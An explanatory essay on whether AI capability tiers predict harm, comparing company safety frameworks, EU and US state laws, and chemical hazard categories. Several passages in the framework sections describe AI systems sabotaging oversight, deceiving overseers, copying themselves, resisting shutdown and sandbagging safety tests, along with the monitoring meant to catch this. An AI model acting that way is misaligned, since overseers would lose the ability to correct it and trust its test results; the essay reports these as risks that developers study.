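# Do discrete capability tiers predict AI risk or mislead regulators?

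## What is a capability tier, and what would it have to predict?

A capability tier is one of a small number of ordered bands into which companies or regulators sort artificial intelligence (AI) models by what they can do. Companies mostly draw the bands for dangers that could hurt very large numbers of people: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside human control. When a model reaches a higher band, its developer takes on new duties, such as tighter security or limits on who may use the model. Lawmakers use their own bands, which sort AI by the computing power used to train it or by the job it does. Decisions about whether to release a model, and on what terms, now often depend on its band, so it matters whether the bands match the harm that AI does. This is hard to settle because a band can fail to match harm in more than one way and still be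 useful.

### Hazard, exposure, safeguards and risk

Safety specialists distinguish hazard from risk, though the words are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is a potential to cause harm, regardless of who encounters it or how often. Salmonella in an egg, the example in EUFIC's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), is a hazard even while the egg sits in the fridge. Exposure is how many people encounter the hazard, how often, and under what conditions. A canteen that serves mayonnaise made with raw egg to four hundred people a day creates far more exposure than one person eating a raw egg once a year. Safeguards are whatever prevents the hazard from causing harm, which in this case is mainly thorough cooking, because it kills the bacteria. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on the hazard, the exposure, and the safeguards.

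*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) expresses the relation between risk and hazard as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. The formula shows that more safeguards reduce a risk without changing the hazard, and that no amount of them brings the risk to zero. It isn't meant for calculation, and it leaves out exposure, which would multiply the hazard. The paper's full definition is stricter and treats a risk as a list of triplets, each containing something that could go wrong, its probability, and the damage if it happens. A hazard is the same list without the probabilities.

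The same scheme applies to AI models. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put its model Astra in its highest tier for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That ability is the hazard, and exposure depends on who can reach the model and which systems it can reach. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, staff who watch for abuse, and the defences of the software under attack. Outsiders can do little with a model kept on an isolated machine, but if anyone can download it, the risk is far larger even though the hazard is the same. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore included release conditions in their estimates of expected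 harm from misuse.

### Tiers, thresholds and their neighbours

A capability threshold is the line between two capability tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, which create three tiers, including the one below High. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must meet the same requirement during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. By OpenAI's definition, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these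 details may change.

People often confuse capability tiers with compute thresholds, which are legal lines set by the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Lawmakers like training compute because it is easy to measure and developers can forecast it before training starts. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore calls it a very imperfect proxy, good for picking out models that deserve a closer look but not for deciding which may go ahead.

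A use-based tier depends on what a system is for. The AI Act's "high-risk" class includes software for ranking job applicants, whether the software is a simple scoring program or one of the most capable models. A model that suggests recipes in one product and screens applicants in another has one capability tier and two use-based tiers. Koessler and colleagues point out that the boundaries between the Act's classes are not based on any stated likelihood and severity of harm, although the classes are commonly described as levels of risk.

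A risk threshold is a limit based on both likelihood and severity. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a plant's risk unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it. AI has no such direct limit because nobody can yet estimate its risk reliably enough. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds more workable. They recommend deciding how much risk is tolerable, working back to the capability at which a model would exceed it, and using that capability as the threshold. They found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, these companies left the probabilities out of the list, so a tier drawn that way measures something close to hazard.

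The vocabulary of tiers obscures the difference between capability and risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines its subject as categories based on expected harm, but notes that in practice most developers have assessed risk by testing capabilities. A developer may therefore label a model "High" after measuring its abilities with some care but hardly assessing its users, attackers and targets.

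### Why companies and governments like bands

Tiers are simple enough that a minister or board member who could not interpret forty test scores can understand that a model has moved from one tier to the next. In principle, tiers also allow comparison between models and between companies, but Anterola and colleagues found that published thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to check whether a model has crossed one.

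The main attraction of tiers is that duties can be attached to them. Caputo and colleagues argue that tiers force a company to say in advance what level of danger it would take seriously and what it would then do. A company that waits until its model is finished and rivals are close behind has a strong incentive to decide that the danger is tolerable. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey from an industry body of large AI developers, describes the arrangement as "if-then", meaning that if a model shows a given ability, stronger protections follow. This lets the developer avoid both paying for safeguards years before they are needed and starting on them too late.

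A threshold that triggers duties gives companies a reason to stay below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that companies may game definitions and thresholds to lighten their obligations, and that general-purpose models are especially hard to fit into any one category. It treats classification schemes as heuristics whose worth depends on how well the categories are drawn.

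### Three tests

A set of tiers can be judged by three tests. The ordering test is whether systems in higher tiers do more harm, on average, than systems in lower ones. The coverage test measures what share of all harm comes from the upper tiers. The action test is whether reaching a tier triggers the right safeguards at the right time.

Tiers can have excellent ordering but poor coverage. Suppose ten models in an upper tier are each involved in 50 harmful incidents a year, while a thousand models in a lower tier are each involved in two. The ordering is excellent because an upper-tier model is involved in 25 times as many incidents as a lower-tier one. But the upper tier accounts for only 500 of the 2,500 incidents, so coverage is 20 percent, and a regulator who watched only that tier would miss the rest. In general, if tier *i* holds *nᵢ* systems that each do average harm *hᵢ*, ordering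 depends only on the *hᵢ*, while coverage depends on the products *nᵢhᵢ*.

Doctors, for example, put patients into four bands by their estimated chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years: low (under 5 percent), borderline (5 to 7.5), intermediate (7.5 to 20) and high (over 20). Patients in the intermediate and high bands typically get cholesterol-lowering drugs. Mount Sinai's *Current Heart Attack Screening Tools Are Not Optimal*, published in November 2025, describes a study in which Anna Mueller and colleagues took 465 patients aged 65 or younger who had just had a first heart attack and worked out which band each would have been in two days earlier. HealthDay's *cardiac screening tools fail to identify many patients at risk* reports that 33 percent would have been in the low band, 12 percent in borderline, 34 percent in intermediate and only 10 percent in high. So 45 percent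 would have fallen below the line for treatment. With a newer calculator that uses more variables, the share rose to 61 percent.

That is poor coverage, but it is not evidence about ordering, because everyone in the sample had a heart attack and the data do not include how many people in each band did not. High-band patients may well have had by far the highest rate. There are few of them, though, and a small risk across a very large number of people in the lower bands can produce more heart attacks in total.

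Coverage can also make a scheme look better than it is. If a regulator drew a line at random and 90 percent of systems happened to land above it, the upper tier would contain about 90 percent of the harm without having predicted anything. A coverage figure means little without the share of systems that the upper tier contains. The ordering test also has a weakness, because harm per system reflects both how dangerous a model is and how many people use it. A mediocre model with a billion users can do more damage than a far more dangerous one with a thousand. Dividing by hours of use would remove that effect, but it would answer a different question, since the number of users is part of what makes a system worth a regulator's attention.

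The action test depends on what people do with the label. A tier can rank models perfectly and still fail the test because it triggers no duty, or because the duty doesn't address how the harm occurs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes controlling access to AI by tiers, raises the second problem. It objects that existing thresholds govern what developers must do as capability rises but barely cover who downstream may obtain that capability. If the danger lies mainly in who gets hold of a model, better testing by the developer will not remove it.

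A tier can also fail because it is assigned too late. OpenAI's Critical tier imposes duties during development, but testers can only examine a model that at least partly exists, so a company that waited for a firm result would begin its precautions late. OpenAI acted earlier with Astra. Two weeks before the company settled on the designation, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach Critical as one reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. To make early action routine, Caputo and colleagues want developers to assign a provisional tier before training begins, test again at checkpoints, and leave a safety buffer below each line so that measurement error does not put a borderline model in the tier beneath.

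Tiers that pass the action test can appear to fail the ordering test. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards, and incident records only show what happened with the safeguards in place. If the models in the top tier really were the most dangerous, but their developers safeguarded them so well that they caused no harm, the records would show more harm from the weaker models. A naive reader would conclude that the tiers ranked the models in the wrong order.

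### Prediction and trigger

Much of the argument about tiers comes from confusing predictions with triggers for action. "Models in this tier will do more harm" is a prediction that events can support or contradict. "When a model reaches this tier, add these safeguards" is a trigger, and its merits depend on what the safeguards prevent and the burdens they impose. The Frontier Model Forum says explicitly that a model with a threshold capability will not necessarily cause harm in its planned setting; reaching the threshold is a reason to assess the model more closely and perhaps to strengthen protections.

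A capability threshold can be a useful trigger for safeguards even if it predicts catastrophe only weakly. Let *p* be the chance that a model above the threshold leads to a catastrophe without added safeguards, *L* the loss from that catastrophe, *r* the fraction of the risk the safeguards remove, and *c* their cost. On a simple cost-benefit comparison, the safeguards are worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the chance is one in a thousand, the loss is $100 billion and the safeguards halve the risk, it makes sense to spend up to $50 million per model, even though 999 of every thousand such models would not have led to a catastrophe without the safeguards.

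A trigger still has to predict something. If *p* were just as high for models below the line, the same calculation would justify the same safeguards for them, and the line would be in the wrong place or should not exist. Models above a catastrophe tier's line must therefore be more likely to cause catastrophe than models below it. The tier can be a sound trigger for catastrophe safeguards even if it predicts poorly which models produce the most fraud, bad advice or broken software.

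### Why everyday incidents cannot settle the matter

The chance of catastrophe is very hard to observe. Suppose a tier and its safeguards cut the yearly probability of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Over three years, the chance of seeing no disaster would be 99.7 percent with the tier and 97 percent without it, so three years without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the tier works. Aviation has the same problem in a more extreme form. American rules hold that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

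One also can't add up small harms and treat the total as equivalent to a large one. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the usual formula of probability times consequence because it gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score whenever the products match. They preferred a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage. Everyday incidents fill in the part of that curve where damage is small and events are common. OpenAI's two tiers concern the far end, where thousands die, and a model can pose a high risk at one end and a low risk at the other.

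Defenders of a tier still can't dismiss every incident record on these grounds, because small events are sometimes precursors of large ones. Caputo and colleagues expect that attackers with AI will break into weakly defended systems before they manage hardened ones, and that existing reporting channels will pick up many of those attacks. Near misses could also serve as early warnings. The Frontier Model Forum is less hopeful about extreme risks in general, which it says typically give too little warning before they arrive in full. Both may be right about different dangers. A run of minor break-ins is evidence about where a cyber tier should begin, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for an engineered pandemic.

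Everyday incidents also matter because regulators and others commonly treat the bottom tier as safe. A company may set a threshold for mass-casualty weapons without promising anything about what falls below it. A regulator that then exempts every model below the threshold from all scrutiny is relying on a prediction about ordinary harm that the company never made, and the ordering and coverage tests apply in full to that prediction.

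## How do current schemes decide which tier a model is in?

Three AI companies and three legislatures wrote the main tier schemes in place at the end of 2026. The companies test what a model can do, and senior staff then judge whether it has crossed a threshold. Lawmakers mostly prefer facts that an outsider can check. But the rules in California, New York and the European Union are based partly on the companies' frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

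### Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the protections that would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable at each. Anthropic called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

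According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "ASL" could at first mean either a set of safeguards or the models that needed them. In October 2024 the company limited the term to safeguards and used a separate list of capability thresholds to determine when it had to adopt stronger ones. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below, because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

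Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed in February 2026. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" to name its existing protections, but it no longer defines levels for future models because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Instead, it describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make once a model crosses a threshold.

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The second concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19 or more. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of specialists so rare that only a few hundred exist worldwide.

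The third threshold covers AI systems that might commit sabotage. It applies when people rely heavily on a system, the system has wide access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and deceive well enough that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends on how a system is used as well as what it can do, so Anthropic labels the column "Capability or usage threshold". The company expects the threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training and testing of their successors.

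The fourth is automated research and development, which Anthropic for now assesses only for AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing.

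Anthropic uses judgement, not a fixed test score, to decide whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that combines capability tests, evidence about how the models behave, and the state of the safeguards. It publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The judgement can be close. In February 2026, under the previous version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence.

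The duties come in two lists, one for Anthropic and one for the whole industry. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. For the second, it extends protections of that strength to more kinds of use. For sabotage, it mainly plans to disclose what its systems can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by models.

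The industry list is more demanding. At the automated-research threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this list if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have catastrophic risk under control and its own protections fall short of theirs. It also says it may pause in other circumstances.

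None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, although earlier versions had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic deals with less extreme harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects.

### OpenAI

OpenAI applies two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. The published text still appears to be version 2, from April 2025. The first version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they did not affect how it ran the scheme.

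OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible route from the capability to severe harm, and to measure the capability. The harm must meet the framework's definition of severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In general, a model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

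| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
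| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, having set in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may be near. If the results leave doubt, the company can commission "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence, including how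 good the tests were, and recommends a decision to the company's leadership.

What OpenAI must do when a model reaches High depends on the area. For self-improvement, it only has to tighten security. For biological and chemical weapons, it must also protect against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders. For cybersecurity, it must do both, and must also guard against the model itself acting harmfully before using it on a large scale inside the company. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

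Astra was the first test of that rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical and was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

In later testing, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

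OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, after judging its safeguards sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the safeguards included an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before staff could use it, and automatic monitoring whenever outside users had the model operate software tools. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI had estimated the computing used for its internal monitoring in August at about a fifth of that used to run the monitored models.

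The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in an area where another company has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

OpenAI studies some dangers without setting thresholds for them. These "research categories" include a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, its ability to undermine safeguards, and "sandbagging", which means performing worse in a safety test than in real use. Nuclear and radiological weapons are also in this group, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

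The first version of OpenAI's framework had levels for persuasion, but the company removed the category in April 2025. It argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI now deals with political manipulation through rules on how people may use its products and how its models should behave.

The scheme is moving towards duties that depend on a model's stage of development or deployment as well as its tier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public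 release.

### Google DeepMind

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each marks the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. The company first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and released the third version in September 2025, so some of the wording may have changed since.

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework sets separate levels for each area of risk, whereas OpenAI uses High and Critical across areas. Most areas have a single level, and a model can reach one without reaching any of the others. The levels for misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough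 that severe harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind added this level five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

Two more levels concern AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The framework also has more exploratory levels for models that might undermine human control, based on how well a model can reason about its own situation and act unnoticed.

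Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests with an alert set below the critical level, so that staff have time to prepare before a model reaches it. Once a model reaches the level, the company must secure it against theft, with stricter security for the more dangerous levels. Before the public gets the model, the developers must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body within the company must approve the safety case. For the levels concerning AI research, the same requirements apply to large-scale use inside Google.

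### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two separate classifications, the first of which sorts AI systems into tiers by use. The top tier covers uses that the Act bans, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The next tier covers high-risk uses. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that already needs independent checks, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list. The list includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing, border control and running critical infrastructure. The third tier, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Act places few or no duties on other uses.

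Under the EU AI Act, a provider normally decides its system's tier itself by comparing the system's intended purpose with the text of the law. It can argue that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task, but not if the system profiles individuals. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and show before selling the system that it meets the Act's standards.

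The second classification is for general-purpose models. Providers of all these models have some documentation duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have more duties. A model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model above the 10^25 compute threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier, using criteria such as test results, the range of tasks the model can do and the number of users. Providers of models in this tier must test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

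The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds capability tiers to the second classification. It is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For models with systemic risk, signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then define measurable tiers for these risks. They must base the tiers on capabilities but may also consider how a model tends to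 behave or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so the company decides in advance what would count as the next level of danger. Each company chooses the boundaries between its tiers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and classifies developers by compute and revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer, and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer. All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers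 must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows the company to use several tiers of thresholds for that decision.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The threshold of 50 people is far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

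New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed at the signing brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold for large developers. It sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

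Companies have kept their own schemes separate from the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic gives "catastrophic risk" its ordinary meaning in its policy and addresses California's numerical definition in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover both California's law and the EU Code. It uses "systemic" risk for the dangers that either one covers. These include harmful manipulation, which is close to a danger that OpenAI removed from its own framework in 2025.

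### What each scheme measures and leaves out

The schemes can treat the same ability differently. Astra's hacking skills put it in OpenAI's top tier for cybersecurity, but Anthropic has no threshold for such skills, and in California they don't affect whether a model counts as a frontier model. Only the EU's use-based tiers name harms such as a biased hiring decision or a wrongly refused loan.

| Scheme | What decides the band | Harms it tracks | Harms it leaves out |
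|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Capability, and for sabotage also how people use the system | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Cyberattacks and nuclear weapons as separate thresholds; persuasion; everyday harms |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Capability | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Persuasion; everyday harms; nuclear weapons and self-copying, which it studies without thresholds |
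| Google DeepMind, third version | Capability, and for one research level its observed effect on AI progress | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research; loss of control | Harms below a severe scale |
| EU AI Act, use-based tiers | Intended use | Threats to health, safety and fundamental rights | Military uses; criminal misuse of general-purpose models |
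| EU AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | Compute as a presumption of capability, then tiers that each company defines | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control; other systemic risks that the company identifies | Harms that do not spread widely |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Compute and the developer's revenue | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI acting without oversight, loss of control | Manipulation; discrimination; incidents too small to count as catastrophic |

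## Have hazard categories for chemicals predicted who gets hurt?

AI companies have used capability tiers only since 2023, so there is little experience to judge them by. Chemical regulators have sorted substances into hazard bands for decades, and laboratories, hospitals and factory inspectors have recorded the harm that followed. We can use those records to apply the ordering, coverage and action tests to the chemical bands. On average, the bands put substances in roughly the right order. But substances in the same band can differ enormously in how many people they kill, and regulators learned this only from the number of deaths.

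### How the categories work

The main international scheme is the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals, or GHS. It has separate sets of categories for different kinds of harm, such as cancer, skin burns and eye damage. The simplest set covers acute oral toxicity, which is how poisonous a substance is when swallowed once or over a short period. This is usually measured by the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a lower LD50 means a more poisonous substance.

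The 2009 edition of the UN text, published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the category cutoffs at 5, 50, 300, 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg. *Assigning hazard categories*, a guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives the wording for the label.

| Category | LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | Signal word | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
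| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Some governments use only part of the list. European Union law has only the first four categories, as REACHonline's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* shows. A substance with an LD50 of 3,000 is therefore in Category 5 under the UN text but in no acute toxicity category in the EU.

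Suppose substance A has an LD50 of 290 and substance B has an LD50 of 310. They differ by 7 percent, but A lands in Category 3, with "Danger" and "Toxic if swallowed", while B lands in Category 4, with "Warning" and "Harmful if swallowed". Substance C, with an LD50 of 1,900, gets the same label as B, although B is about six times as poisonous. Someone who saw only the labels would think B was closer in toxicity to C than to A.

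The difference between A and B is also far smaller than the measurement error. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) compared repeated tests of the same substances and estimated a margin of uncertainty of 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, which means the LD50 could be about 1.7 times higher or lower than the measured figure. A's LD50 could therefore be roughly 170 to 500 and B's roughly 180 to 540, so the two results do not show which substance is more poisonous.

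With a margin that wide, much of each category lies too close to a limit for a single test to show which category a chemical belongs in. In Category 4, which runs from 300 to 2,000, only measured values between about 520 and 1,150 are far enough from both limits. Category 5 is so narrow that no value in it is far enough from both.

### Does a second test give the same category?

Karmaus and colleagues examined how often a repeat test changes a substance's category, using 7,574 results for 2,441 substances that laboratories had tested on rats more than once. They reported that a repeat test gives the same category about 60 percent of the time on average, ranging from 49 percent for Category 2 to 75 percent for Category 5, in which they put everything above 2,000 mg/kg. About four in ten substances had results in more than one category. For one compound, two studies gave LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560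 mg/kg, which would put it in Category 1 and Category 4 respectively.

The researchers found that a substance's structure, physical properties or uses could not explain the disagreement. They concluded that it probably came from natural variation among the animals or differences in how laboratories ran the test.

The 60 percent figure is rough, for two reasons. The databases often listed one study several times, so the researchers limited repeats of the same value for a substance. Some of those repeats were probably separate studies that agreed, and losing them makes the test look less reliable than it is. The formula makes the test look more reliable than it is. For each category, it takes every substance with at least one result there and calculates what share of that substance's results fell in the category, including the one that qualified it. A substance tested twice, with two different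 answers, still contributes one match out of two. The share of substances with results in more than one category does not depend on that formula, and at 40 percent it is high enough to show that many substances are not classified consistently.

Most of the disagreements were small. For every category, at least 88 percent of the results for substances that had ever been in it fell in that category or an adjacent one. Only about 1 percent of the results for substances that had ever been in Category 5 fell in Categories 1 to 3. Category 1, the top of the scale, was less dependable. About a tenth of the results for substances that had ever been in it fell in Category 4 or 5, although there were only 53 such substances.

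Acute poisoning is one of the simpler things to measure. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026), a later review, covered 27 publications on how well animal tests repeat. Agreement above 75 percent was rare. Even two tests for hormone effects with yes-or-no results repeated only 72 and 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

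Repeated eye and skin tests agreed most often on the least and most harmful substances, and least often on those in between. In one analysis of eye tests on rabbits, repeats confirmed a finding of no irritation 94 percent of the time, serious damage 73 percent of the time, and the mildest category of irritation 16 percent of the time. When other researchers merged the two middle categories, agreement rose to 71 percent in one analysis and 88 percent in another. The review warns against treating a variable test as invalid, and that seems right, because a noisy test can still sort a thousand substances into a useful order while getting many individual ones wrong. The variability becomes a problem when a legal duty for a particular product depends on one result.

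### Is hazard the wrong thing to sort by?

There is also an older dispute about what the bands should describe, which better tests would not settle. Some regulators act on hazard alone and restrict a substance if, for example, it can cause cancer at some dose. Others first consider how much of it people will be exposed to. Critics of the first approach say it leads to bans on substances that pose almost no danger in practice. Its defenders say waiting for a full estimate of risk leaves people exposed.

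Doe, Boobis and colleagues argue in *The codification of hazard and its impact* (2021) that the real problem is having too few bands. They describe three levels at which a regulator can record a hazard. Level 1 has two bands, hazardous and not hazardous. Level 2 has several, which separate substances by how severe the effect is or how small a dose causes it, as the acute toxicity categories do. Level 3 gives each substance its own place on a continuous scale, usually a number such as an acceptable daily intake. Toxicologists find that number by studying how the effect changes with dose and then applying a safety factor. One of the ten authors worked for Syngenta, a pesticide maker with an obvious interest in the outcome, but readers can check most of the argument against the rules.

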